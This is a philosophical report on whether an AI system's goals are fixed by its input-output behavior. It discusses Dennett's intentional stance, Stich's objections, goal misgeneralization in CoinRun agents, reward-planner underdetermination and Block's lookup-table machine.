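# Whether an AI system's goals reduce to its input-output behavior

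## What it would mean to reduce a goal to behavior

People who build, study and use AI systems often say that a chatbot wants to please its users, a game-playing agent wants the coin, or a coding assistant wants the tests to pass. This report uses "goal claim" for any statement of the form "this system wants X" or "this system pursues X". Some goal claims are loose talk, but others matter because much of the worry about AI safety concerns systems whose goals conflict with those of people. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) point out in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that this discussion mostly assumes that AI systems will have goals. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), researchers have no established method for attributing goals to AI systems.

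It is unclear what makes a claim about a system's goals true. Its truth may depend only on what the system would output for each possible input. In that case, two systems that would always produce the same outputs have the same goals, whatever happens inside them. Its truth may also depend on how the system produces its outputs, in which case two systems could always behave identically even though only one of them has goals.

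### Functions, mechanisms and an invariance test

A neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. In the standard description (Millière and Buckner, *The Philosophy of Language Models*, 2026), each unit adds up its weighted inputs, applies a fixed function to the total and passes the result to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights. Seen from the outside, the network turns inputs into outputs. A language model takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). After "To be or not to", for example, it gives "be" a high probability.

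A network's input-output function maps every possible input history, including those nobody will ever type, to a probability distribution over outputs. For a system that acts in an environment, such as a game-playing agent, this function is usually called a policy. It is distinct from the network's mechanism, which is the internal states and steps that produce the outputs.

Different mechanisms can compute the same function. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) studies one of the simplest networks that show this. The network multiplies its input x by a matrix W₁ to get its hidden activity, then multiplies that by a matrix W₂ to get its output, W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ can change the hidden activity, but every input still gives the same output because Q and its inverse cancel. For example, if the matrices are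 single numbers, a network with weights 2 and 3 and a network with weights 6 and 1 both multiply their input by 6, but an input of 1 gives a hidden value of 2 in the first and 6 in the second. Braun and colleagues even found weights that keep the outputs on the training items correct while the hidden activity, plotted over those items, forms the shape of an elephant.

This suggests a test for whether a property belongs to the behavior or to something behind it. A property is behavioral if any two networks that compute the same function either both have it or both lack it. More formally, if f(N) is the function that network N computes, a property P is behavioral when f(N) = f(M) implies that P is true of N exactly when it is true of M.

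The property "never outputs the word *lobster*" passes the invariance test, because if two networks give the same probabilities on every input and one always gives *lobster* zero probability, so does the other. The test concerns what a property depends on, not how hard it is to detect, so a property can pass even if nobody could check it by trying prompts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ different prompts of 100 tokens, and *lobster* might turn up after just one of them.

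Having ten layers does not reduce to input-output behavior, because a network with a different number of layers can behave identically. A linear network with ten layers multiplies its input by ten matrices in turn. The product of those matrices is a single matrix, so a one-layer network can compute the same function. Layers can also be added to a nonlinear network without changing its output. If the units in a layer pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, an engineer can insert another such layer after it that copies the result.

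(What counts as output matters a bit here. A ten-layer network may well take longer to answer than its one-layer twin, and someone with a stopwatch could then tell them apart. The input-output function, as defined above, covers which outputs follow which inputs and leaves out speed.)

Goals reduce to behavior if claims about them pass the invariance test, meaning that any two systems with the same input-output function have the same goals. Anyone who denies that goals reduce to behavior should be able to describe, at least in principle, two such systems with different goals.

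### Three accounts of having a goal

Behaviorism is the view that having a goal consists in being disposed to behave in certain ways. The relevant version is analytical behaviorism, a doctrine about what mental terms mean, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* attributes to Gilbert Ryle and, less certainly, to the later Wittgenstein. On this view, saying that someone wants coffee describes what they would do in various situations, not an inner state. Because dispositions cover situations that never come up, a behaviorist looks to an AI system's whole input-output function, of which its actual behavior is only a sample.

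Interpretationism is the view that a system has a goal if and only if ascribing that goal to it explains its behavior well. Goldstein and Levinstein name Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett as prominent defenders; Dennett applied the idea even to thermostats. In Goldstein and Levinstein's summary, a system's desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for those actions to promote them. Beliefs and desires therefore have to be ascribed together. Interpretationism differs from behaviorism in its appeal to explanation, since a system has a goal only if ascribing it explains the behavior well compared with other accounts.

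Internalism here means the view that having a goal requires a certain kind of mechanism, such as an internal state that represents the goal and guides action. Philosophers usually call this representationalism and associate it with Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske. According to Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, the state must carry information, have content that can be evaluated against the world, be able to cause things, and play a certain role in how the system functions. Internalists can allow that two systems with the same input-output function have different goals. The usual example is Ned Block's imagined machine, which looks up every reply in a giant table. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) takes a similar approach, looking for an internal state that encodes a subgoal while a model writes code. It treats Dennett's definition as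 purely behavioral and warns that language models, which learn to imitate people, may produce goal-like text without having goals.

### What a goal is, and how anyone would know

People fairly often confuse what counts as evidence for a goal with what a goal is. A rash, for example, is evidence of measles, but measles is a viral infection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates behaviorism as an attitude, which demands behavioral evidence for any psychological hypothesis, from behaviorism as a doctrine about what mental states are. It finds little to dispute in the attitude. It also describes the step from "behavior is our evidence for belief" to "believing consists in behavior" as short and in some ways appealing, which may be why people take it without noticing.

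A person can hold that goals are internal states and still infer them from behavior, as most people do with one another every day. A behaviorist can also study a network's weights without contradiction, because that could be the easiest way to learn what the network would do on prompts nobody has tried.

Disagreements about how to study goals don't always match disagreements about what goals are. Goldstein and Levinstein expect the representationalist's task to get easier as researchers learn more about the insides of language models, since those insides are fully open to inspection. Friedman and Duede doubt that internal access is enough. They distinguish believing something from merely accepting it for practical purposes, as a defense lawyer may accept a client's innocence for the length of a trial. Both states can guide action, so a probe (a small classifier trained to read information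 from a network's internal activity) could easily find something that fits either description. To tell belief from acceptance, researchers have to change the practical stakes and watch what happens. This seems right as a point about evidence, and an internalist about belief or desire can agree with all of it.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, are more pessimistic about both methods. They argue that behavioral measures and internal probes both assume that one can list and specify the candidate goals, and they ask how anyone would distinguish the goal of winning a tennis match from the goal of winning it in under some number of minutes. Further observation can distinguish some such pairs, for example by showing how the player acts as time runs short, but the list of finer variants has no obvious end. They conclude that nobody can objectively measure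 goal-directedness, the degree to which pursuit of some goal explains a system's behavior, and that a score only indicates how well a formal model fits the system. This conclusion challenges an internalist who hopes to find the goal in the activations. An interpretationist could accept much of it, since interpretationists already take having a goal to be only a matter of good fit.

### Three gaps

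Someone trying to infer an AI system's goal from its observed behavior faces three separate gaps: between the observed outputs and the system's full input-output function, between that function and a goal, and between that function and the mechanism that computes it.

An experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the gap between a system's observed outputs and its input-output function. The researchers used reinforcement learning (training by trial and numerical reward) to teach agents to play CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles, and its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The agents became good at reaching it, and an observer would naturally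 have said that they wanted the coin. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents mostly ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level.

On the training levels, "get the coin" and "go right" require the same moves, so no amount of footage from those levels could have distinguished the two goals. Moving the coin distinguished them, but the scores still need careful interpretation because a coin often lies in the agent's path. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent picked up the displaced coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. *CoinRun* tentatively attributes the difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, and reports that the agent continued right past the coin.

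The agent's goal might have been to reach the end wall rather than to go right. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it in 114 cases, and each time it passed through and kept moving right. They acknowledge that other objectives could still explain the behavior they observed, but each new kind of level rules out some of them.

Changing the training levels produces new agents with new policies, so their success is not direct evidence of what the original agent wanted. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the resulting agents were far better at going for the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find coins anywhere. These results show that two policies can both reach a coin at the end of the level yet behave very differently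 on other levels.

More observation narrows this gap, but it may not narrow the gap between function and mechanism. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents two small networks that have identical input-output behavior when the output is read after a fixed delay. In one, four noisy units feed back into each other; in the other, the signal runs down a chain with no feedback. Integrated information, a quantity that one theory identifies with consciousness, is 0.28 bits for the looped network and zero for the chain. Trials that set the input and read the output at that delay give no evidence about which network one has, however many are run. Recording a single interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. Every network with feedback has a feed-forward counterpart with the same input-output law at any chosen delay.

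The CoinRun agent's training method uses an actor, which picks the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic assigned the highest value to positions right by the wall, and that the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. Inferring the agent's goal from the critic would therefore give "reach the wall", but the actor ran through the wall. An internalist can reply that the critic was the wrong place to look, because it guides training and doesn't choose moves during play. That reply is reasonable, but it relies on a view about which internal states count as goals, and examining the agent's internal states does not by itself supply that view.

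### Policies, reward functions and planners

The remaining gap is between the input-output function and the goal. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) isolates this gap by supposing that an observer already knows an agent's whole policy. The observer can then predict every action and would learn nothing from watching longer, but must still determine which goal the policy serves. To address that question, the paper separates three things that people ordinarily conflate when they talk about wanting.

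Take a robot in a house with two rooms, a hall and a kitchen. Its state is the room it is in, and its two possible actions are to stay or switch rooms. A policy assigns an action to each state, so there are four possible policies. Suppose the robot's policy is to switch in the hall and stay in the kitchen.

A reward function is a formal stand-in for a goal. It gives a number to each state and action. If the goal is to be in the kitchen, the reward function R might give 1 to any action that leaves the robot there and 0 to any other:

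| State | Action | Reward R | What the robot does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hall | Stay | 0 | |
| Hall | Switch | 1 | Takes this action |
| Kitchen | Stay | 1 | Takes this action |
| Kitchen | Switch | 0 | |

A planner is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it encodes how rational or biased the agent is. The greedy planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward in each state. The greedy planner and R form a compatible pair, meaning that together they yield the robot's observed policy. A perverse planner that always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward would return the opposite policy from the same R, and the robot would leave the kitchen and then stay in the hall.

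The numbers in R are partly arbitrary, but this is harmless. If we halve every reward and add 0.25, rewards of 1 and 0 become 0.75 and 0.25, and the greedy planner makes the same choices. So does a planner that looks further ahead, provided that the agent cannot change how long the episode lasts. In that case, multiplying by a positive number scales every total by the same factor, and adding a constant raises every total by the same amount. Armstrong and Mindermann note that rescaling does not change the preference ordering. The reward functions express the same goal in different units, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit express the same temperature.

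The provisos matter. In CoinRun, reaching the coin ends the level, so with a bonus of 1 for every step, an agent would get more reward by waiting until the 1,000-step limit than by collecting the coin for 10. Some planners respond to the size of rewards as well as their order. A noisy planner that picks actions with probability proportional to the exponential of their reward would have the robot leave the hall about 73% of the time under R. Halving the rewards would lower that to about 62%, even though the kitchen would still rank above the hall.

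A reward function implies behavior only when combined with a planner. Analytical behaviorism has a similar problem. A long-standing objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Roderick Chisholm, is that translating one mental term into behavior nearly always requires another mental term. For example, arriving at the dentist's at 2pm expresses the belief that one has a 2pm appointment only if one also wants to be on time. For reward functions, Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any policy can be produced from any reward function by some planner, so the policy alone cannot identify the goal.

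Researchers who infer goals from behavior supply the missing assumptions themselves. For example, Langosco and colleagues count a policy as goal-directed if its path through the environment is more probable under a mixture of reward-seeking agents than under a mixture of arbitrary policies. This test requires an assumption about how closely agents follow their rewards, which serves as the planner, and a prior, which weights the possible reward functions before any behavior is observed. On a small grid, the method gave sensible results. It assigned a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading for the goal's old location was goal-directed, and about 0.07 that an agent was goal-directed when it had memorized a route and got lost after its starting point moved. Langosco and colleagues concede that a useful prior over objectives is generally hard to define outside such toy settings.

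## Whether a thermostat or a chess computer wants anything

A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the boiler on when the room is colder than that and off when it is warmer. People casually say that it wants the room warm and that a chess computer wants to win, but few would say either machine wants things the way a hungry dog wants food. Engineers know how both machines work, so ignorance of their mechanisms can't explain disagreement about whether they want anything.

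### Ryle's dispositions and the missing belief

On Gilbert Ryle's 1949 analysis of mental terms, a thermostat might count as wanting something. Ryle compared many of these terms to "brittle". To call a glass brittle is to say roughly that it would shatter if something struck it, not to describe an event inside it. Likewise, for Anna to want an ice cream cone is for her to be disposed to take one if offered, to cross the road to the ice cream van, and to complain if it drives off. A thermostat also has dispositions, though fewer than Anna has.

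Chisholm's objection, which Peter Geach also raised, applies here. Anna reaches for the cone only if she believes it is one. If she thinks it is the plastic model from the shop window, she leaves it alone, however much she wants ice cream. She must also have no stronger conflicting desire, such as saving the last cone for her brother. On the repaired definition, Anna wants a cone if she would reach for whatever she believes to be one, provided she doesn't want something incompatible more. This definition of "wants" uses both "believes" and "wants", and a behavioral definition of "believes" would have to mention desire again.

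This rules out defining any single desire by behavior alone. But Anna's beliefs and desires taken together might still depend only on the whole of her behavior, so goals may still pass the invariance test. One act is a bit like the equation x + y = 6, which fixes neither x nor y. More acts add equations, and a further assumption about how beliefs and desires fit together might narrow the solutions.

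### Predicting a chess computer

In *True Believers*, Daniel Dennett (1981) proposes predicting a system's behavior by assuming that it is a rational agent. The predictor works out what the system ought to believe and want, given its place in the world and its purpose, then predicts that it will act to further those desires in light of those beliefs. Because the method ascribes beliefs and desires together, it never has to define one desire by itself.

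Under Dennett's rules, the predictor assumes the system believes the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. Ascribing a false belief requires a specific explanation, such as a lie from someone the believer had reason to trust. The predictor assumes that people have basic desires, such as those for survival, food and comfort, and that they also want whatever they believe is the best means to satisfy them. The predictor starts by assuming the system is perfectly rational and then assumes less rationality as needed.

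Dennett distinguishes three ways to predict what a chess computer will do. From the physical stance, you calculate how its electrical state changes after each key press until a move appears. This should work in principle, but nobody could finish the calculation. From the design stance, you ignore the physical details and assume that the machine does what its program specifies. That fails if the machine breaks down, just as you can't tell from an alarm clock's design how it will behave when full of liquid helium. From the intentional stance, you ask what a good player would do. You might predict that the computer won't take your knight because it knows that it would then lose its rook, and it doesn't want to lose its rook.

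The intentional stance rarely narrows the options to a single move, but it does reduce them. Dennett guesses that in a typical position perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves have any merit. If there are 30 legal moves, narrowing them to six raises the chance of a correct guess from 1 in 30 to 1 in 6, provided the machine plays one of the six.

Dennett's account does not attribute goals to everything that can be described as having them. He considers the lectern in his lecture room, which one could describe as believing that it stands at the center of the civilized world and wanting to stay there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern won't move, but he excludes the lectern because everyone already knew that, and the belief and desire were chosen to fit. Attributing beliefs and desires to a chess computer, however, gives its opponent predictions they did not already have.

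### The pattern the Martians miss

Excluding the lectern because it isn't useful to ascribe beliefs and desires to it raises the question of who must find such ascriptions useful. Dennett takes up an objection from Robert Nozick, who imagined Martians so clever that people are as simple to them as thermostats are to engineers. They can predict the stock market from the motions of particles, so they don't need to ascribe beliefs to anyone. If having beliefs and desires depends on whether a predictor needs to ascribe them, people seem to have none from the Martians' point of view.

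Dennett replies that observers can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but that how well it would work is an objective fact. In his example, a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, and Martians predict the exact movements of his fingers and vibrations of his vocal cords. They miss something if they fail to see that countless other movements, even by other people, would have affected the market in the same way. These movements have in common that each is a way of ordering the shares.

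In another example, a Martian competes at prediction with a human who overhears one side of a phone call. Mrs. Gardner learns that her husband will be home within the hour with his boss, and asks him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only by tracking an enormous number of details, including how the car slows at an intersection five miles away to avoid a collision, and the human's success looks like magic to it.

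These examples support Dennett's realism about patterns, on which beliefs and desires are real because they describe regularities that survive many changes in physical detail. Such regularities concern what would happen if things were different, so for an AI system they belong to the full input-output function and could easily be missing from a small sample of its behavior. In CoinRun, "wants the coin" described the agent's behavior well in the training levels but no longer fit once the coin was moved.

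### What the thermostat is connected to

Dennett describes the thermostat as an extreme borderline case. He first grants it about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, and then removes most of their content. The thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. Its control unit turns something on when a signal falls below a threshold. An engineer could connect the same unit to a float and a valve to keep a water tank full, or connect it differently to regulate the speed of a train.

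One complication for the invariance test is that two control units can have the same mechanism and the same mapping from input signals to output signals, while one keeps a room warm and the other keeps a tank full. If they want different things, the difference lies in what they are connected to. Describing the inputs as temperatures and water levels removes the problem, because the two systems no longer have the same input-output function. A claim that two systems behave identically therefore has to specify where each system ends and how its inputs and outputs are described.

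*Intentionality* (Dennett and Haugeland, 1987) describes a soft-drink machine that engineers built to accept U.S. quarters. Its owners move it to Panama, where it accepts quarter-balboas of the same weight and size. Accepting a quarter-balboa was a mistake in the United States but is correct in Panama, where accepting a U.S. quarter is now a mistake, although nothing inside the machine has changed. The purposes of the people who build and use the machine determine which coins it is supposed to detect.

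Some philosophers conclude that artifacts get their purposes only from people, and that a chess computer's goal of beating its opponent really belongs to its makers. Dennett and Haugeland regard this as a persuasive theme, not really an argument. They favor an approach in which human mental states don't have any special, underived kind of meaning either.

Dennett then asks what would happen if engineers gradually improved the thermostat. They might give it an eye that can spot shivering people, an ear, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to choose and buy its own fuel. Each addition requires more complicated machinery inside and makes it harder to put the device to another use without reorganizing it. Eventually it becomes practically impossible to interpret its states as about anything other than heating this room. Dennett sees "no magic moment" at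 which the device starts to have real representations.

Dennett holds that his criterion "puts a severe constraint on the internal constitution of a genuine believer," so he is not a crude behaviorist who ignores what happens inside. But he looks for internal representations only after the intentional stance has succeeded, and he counts an internal state as a representation because of its role in regulating the system's behavior.

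He even expects some version of the language-of-thought hypothesis to prove correct. On this hypothesis, the brain encodes beliefs in structures made of parts, much as sentences are made of words. He reasons that slightly more versatile behavior tends to require vastly more complicated machinery, yet the brain is finite and keeps learning new things, so it presumably reuses parts as a language does. He treats this as an empirical guess about what produces the pattern, and someone who doubts it can still accept that the pattern exists.

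Dennett also allows that two interpretations might predict a person's behavior about equally well, and better than any other interpretation could. In that case, both patterns are really there, and there may be no further fact about which set of desires the person has. He thinks radically different rivals are a negligible problem in practice for humans, and cites John McCarthy's comparison with code-breaking, where a longer coded message is less likely to have two unrelated solutions. This optimism depends on assuming rationality. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that without a restriction on planners, any goal can fit any policy, however long the record of behavior.

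Whether a thermostat wants anything depends on the version of interpretationism. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) distinguishes two versions, following the philosopher William Child. Pure interpretationism says that a system has a desire if it can be interpreted as having it, so even thermometers may have desires. Supplemented interpretationism adds a background condition. According to *AI Wellbeing*, Dennett's condition is that ascribing beliefs and desires to a system must explain it better than treating it as a physical object or an artifact. The thermostat probably fails that test, because the rule "on below 20 degrees, off above" already predicts everything it does. The chess computer passes for nearly everyone who plays against it. *True Believers* is more permissive about the thermostat, since Dennett thinks that trying to separate systems that really have beliefs from those that merely seem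 to is an endless task.

### Stich's objections

In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, an essay from the early 1980s reprinted in his collected papers, the philosopher Stephen Stich (2011) first objects to the assumption of rationality. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives him the wrong change, Stich assumes that the boy is bad at sums, not that he wants to cheat or has a strange belief about the value of quarters. Someone with a severe allergy to chocolate can also want a chocolate bar badly enough to eat it, which is hard to explain if a system's desires are the ones it ought to have.

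Stich finds two replies in Dennett's writings. The hard line keeps the ideal of rationality and says that belief-desire description breaks down when people are irrational. Stich thinks this is plainly false of the lemonade seller, whose mistake anyone can describe. The soft line allows for agents with particular weaknesses in memory or reasoning, which we discover by observation. Dennett was wary of building a fixed level of error into the theory, and compared it to a rule of chess that permits a certain number of illegal moves. In a later paper he was friendlier to the idea. He granted that people learn a good deal about one another's lapses from experience, but insisted that they add this knowledge to a basic framework of rationality.

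The soft line seems the better answer, and Stich agrees, but it leaves rather vague what a system "ought" to want. Stich asks whether a frog ought to want as many offspring as possible, and doubts that the question has a clear meaning. The CoinRun agent raises a similar question. It ought to want the coin, given the purpose of its training, but saying that it wants to go right predicts its behavior better. Dennett's method begins with a system's purpose, but his criterion is predictive success, so he should favor the second ascription. Stich's own proposal drops the ideal and compares others with ourselves. On that view, claims about belief and desire become less clear as a system's reasoning becomes less like ours, which would be a problem for claims about AI.

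His other objection concerns mechanism. Stich retells Dennett's example of a woman, Mary, and two robots, Ruth and Sally. Ruth's internal processes closely match Mary's. Sally has the same input-output function as Ruth but computes it quite differently. Her delays and errors may differ, but her ordinary actions are the same as the others'. Dennett says that ascribing Mary's beliefs and desires to Sally predicts her actions just as well as ascribing them to Ruth predicts Ruth's. From the intentional stance, all three want the same things, so Dennett's view directly endorses the invariance test.

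Stich thinks that Dennett doesn't fully believe that being predictable from the intentional stance is enough for having beliefs. In a 1980 reply to Stich, Dennett said that on his account people would still count as believers after almost any discovery in psychology, except science-fiction ones, such as finding out that some "people" are puppets controlled remotely by Martians. Stich asks why this should matter, since the puppets would be as predictable from the intentional stance as anyone else. He concludes that the concept of belief that matters morally depends partly on what goes on in the head.

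The puppet case is a weaker argument against the invariance test than it looks, because the puppet has an extra input, the Martians' radio signal. If someone jams the signal, the puppet collapses, but Mary is unaffected. The two therefore have different input-output functions, and the best explanation of the puppet's behavior probably ascribes the goals to the Martians. Stich needs a case without this difference, in which the suspicious mechanism is entirely inside the body.

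### Does safety depend only on behavior?

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have debated a version of this question. Adam Shimi argued that they should define goal-directedness by a system's complete behavior across all environments. Researchers want the concept to help predict whether a system will be safe and competitive with other systems, and Shimi held that those properties depend only on what the system does. If goal-directedness depended on anything else, two equally safe and competitive systems could differ in goal-directedness, which Shimi thought would undermine the prediction. On this view, a network's internal structure can help researchers work out how goal-directed it is, but is not part of the definition.

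The argument needs an extra premise, which Shimi stated, that systems that differ in goal-directedness always differ in safety. If safety depends only on a system's input-output function, then two systems with the same function are equally safe. The extra premise is needed to conclude that they are also equally goal-directed.

One critic replied by comparing goal-directedness to anger. Knowing that someone is angry helps predict whether they are safe to be around, but two equally angry people can differ in how dangerous they are, perhaps because one is tired and goes to bed. Anger also includes things that behavior may not show, such as fantasies of punching someone, and people can pretend to be angry. So a property can be useful for predicting behavior even if it can't be defined by behavior. Another critic added that goal-directedness is more naturally seen as a cause of behavior, and that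 a cause can depend on things its effects don't reveal.

Shimi agreed that the original argument probably failed, but kept the intuition that systems behaving identically in every possible situation should count as equally goal-directed. If real and pretended anger always led to the same actions, the difference wouldn't matter to someone who only wanted to avoid being punched. That seems right, but the difference could still exist even if this person can ignore it.

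The first critic also doubted that two generally intelligent systems could behave identically without thinking in much the same way, except in the imaginary case of an infinite table. As a practical example, the critic used AlphaGo, a Go-playing program that searches through possible continuations. One of its networks also plays well without the search. It would be hard to tell from observed games that the two work differently, but knowing that they do helps predict their moves in new positions. If they would choose different moves in some position, they don't have the same input-output function, so the example is about how much observed games can reveal, not about systems that behave identically.

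Other alignment researchers accept the intentional stance as an account of agency but doubt that it can support an argument about AI risk. Such arguments predict what a system will do in circumstances unlike any yet observed. Even if people have successfully predicted a system's behavior by attributing a goal to it, that doesn't explain why their predictions should hold in new circumstances. These researchers want a further basis for the predictions, such as knowledge of the system's mechanism or of the kinds of solution that training tends to produce.

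### The case that language models have desires

*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) spells out what interpretationists mean by explaining behavior well. A good explanation predicts accurately, covers many circumstances that can be specified independently, and makes its predictions easy to derive. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground is a poor explanation, because nobody can tell when the apple wants to fall independently of whether it falls. Saying that a person wants coffee is a better one, because it also predicts that they will stop after a few cups and may want more the next day.

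Suppose someone tells a language model that Lu is a professor of French history and asks for a list of Lu's features. The model may answer that Lu does research, holds office hours and reads French. A full explanation of this answer would involve the training data and billions of weights, and nobody could use it to predict the next answer. It is far easier to say that the model believes Lu is a professor and knows what professors are like. Ascribing beliefs can work even when the model makes an error. If it says without evidence that Lu teaches at Harvard, one can predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge. Lederman and Mahowald concede that wildly inconsistent answers to further questions would count against ascribing such beliefs.

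Lederman and Mahowald use invented names to argue that a model may have intentions. Asked for a story that gives a historical figure a new name, a model might call Robespierre "Marion Starlight". On a standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to refer to someone with it, so if the new name really refers to Robespierre, the model seems to have had that intention. They treat this as some evidence for beliefs, desires and intentions, but acknowledge that a skeptic could deny that the name refers to anyone. The argument provides little evidence about which lasting goals a model might have.

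Failures on particular tasks don't refute the case by themselves. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, point out that language models have trouble counting the r's in "strawberry" because they receive the word in chunks, not letter by letter. Widespread disorder in a model's behavior would be a more serious problem. Goldstein and Levinstein note that a language model could meet several proposed requirements for internal representation and still behave too haphazardly to count as having beliefs and desires. In that respect, interpretationism can be more demanding than a theory that requires only representations.

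Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman have since defended what they call objective interpretationism. They hold that desires exist if the best theory of behavior includes them, just as tectonic plates exist if the best theory of geology includes them. The theory of behavior need not mention structured internal representations. They also treat each conversation with a model as a separate agent. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, likewise ascribes "quasi-desires" to entities tied to the memory of a conversation. Behavior can support a claim about a system's goals only once someone has specified the system. If one user asks a model to play a miser and another asks it to play a spendthrift, no simple set of desires fits the model as a whole, but one may fit each conversation quite well.

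The case for ascribing desires also depends on which rival explanations are available. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, consider two people playing a ruthless queen and a bard in a game of Dungeons and Dragons. Ascribing desires to the queen helps predict the game, but they deny that she has a mind, because an explanation with only the players' two minds is simpler and more robust than one that adds minds for the two characters. They argue that no comparably good explanation leaves out the characters that language models play, so they find it plausible that, if interpretationism is true, those characters have minds.

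Interpretationists still have to say whether a rival explanation must describe the system's actual mechanism. Suppose two programs always give the same replies, one by following a short list of rules and the other by running a huge network. The list can be used to predict the replies of both. If a good explanation only has to predict behavior efficiently, the list is an equally strong rival to an explanation in terms of desires for both programs. They then get the same verdict, and interpretationism passes the invariance test. If a good explanation must also describe how the replies are produced, the list explains only the first program. The second might then have desires that the first lacks, in which case interpretationism fails the test.

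## A lookup table that answers like a person

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that would reply as sensibly as an intelligent person in every possible conversation of a fixed length. He argued that the machine would have no intelligence. His argument was about intelligence, and it isn't obvious that it also applies to goals.

### Block's machine

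Block uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason, not being cleverer than other people. He starts from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. A behaviorist could define intelligence as a disposition to pass this test, but human judges are a poor standard. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA fooled people in short conversations by spotting key words such as "father" and giving stock replies. A judge might also reject an intelligent machine because its style seemed mechanical.

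Block therefore drops the judge and gives the behaviorist a stronger definition, in which intelligence is the disposition to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He grants, for the sake of argument, that someone could define "sensible" without mentioning the mind. He then replaces "disposition" with "capacity", because an intelligent person who is paralyzed or pretending to be stupid has the capacity to reply sensibly but not the disposition.

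In Block's counterexample, the conversation has a fixed length, say one hour. There are only finitely many conversations that people could type in that time. Programmers list all those in which one party's remarks are sensible throughout, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine searches its list for conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its next sentence, B. When the judge replies with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues this way until the hour is up.

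The machine can respond sensibly to anything the judge types, so it meets the definition. But Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block concludes that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism. On this view, two systems could match in everything they do and would do, even though only one of them is intelligent.

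Block admits that sensible replies aren't necessarily the exact replies a particular person would give. He suggests that the programmers could work out Aunt Bertha's replies from a psychological theory of her. An exact match is easier to describe for a language model. A model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum prompt length has finitely many possible prompts. In principle, someone could run the model on every prompt and record the probabilities it gives for the next token. The resulting table would have the same input-output function as the model, and making it would require no imagination or theory of anyone's mind.

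Block thinks a system can be intelligent without working as people do. He imagines Martians who trade with us and contribute to our journals, but whose minds turn out to run on different engineering principles. Calling them unintelligent for that reason would be chauvinism. He claims only that producing sensible replies by looking them up in a vast memory doesn't amount to intelligence.

### The size of the table

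Block uses an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, and arbitrarily supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour-long conversation might contain 100 sentences, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings. A machine could store fewer strings by arranging them in a branching tree, with a single reply to each of the judge's remarks. Only the judge's 50 sentences would then create new branches, so the tree would have (10¹⁵)⁵⁰ = 10⁷⁵⁰ complete paths.

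This is still far too many. The observable universe has a volume of about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths (a Planck length is far smaller than an atomic nucleus), so each of those tiny cubes would have to hold more than 10⁵⁶⁴ paths. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, gets a much bigger table by allowing longer messages. He estimates about 10³⁶⁷ possible inputs per turn, even after excluding most gibberish. Fifty turns would give about 10¹⁸³⁵⁰ paths. (McDermott's own total is 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰, but nothing depends on the difference.)

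### Pain that never shows

Block's machine behaves intelligently without being intelligent. Hilary Putnam had already imagined the reverse for pain, a mental state without the behavior. His *Brains and Behavior* (1965) describes "super-spartans", who have trained themselves never to wince, scream or groan. They feel pain and dislike it, and may say so in a pleasant, even voice. "Super-super-spartans" don't talk about pain at all and pretend not to know the word. One of them may be thinking that he will scream if the pain lasts another minute, and that screaming would disgrace his family, but he shows no sign of it. If being in pain were a disposition to behave in certain ways, these people would never be in pain.

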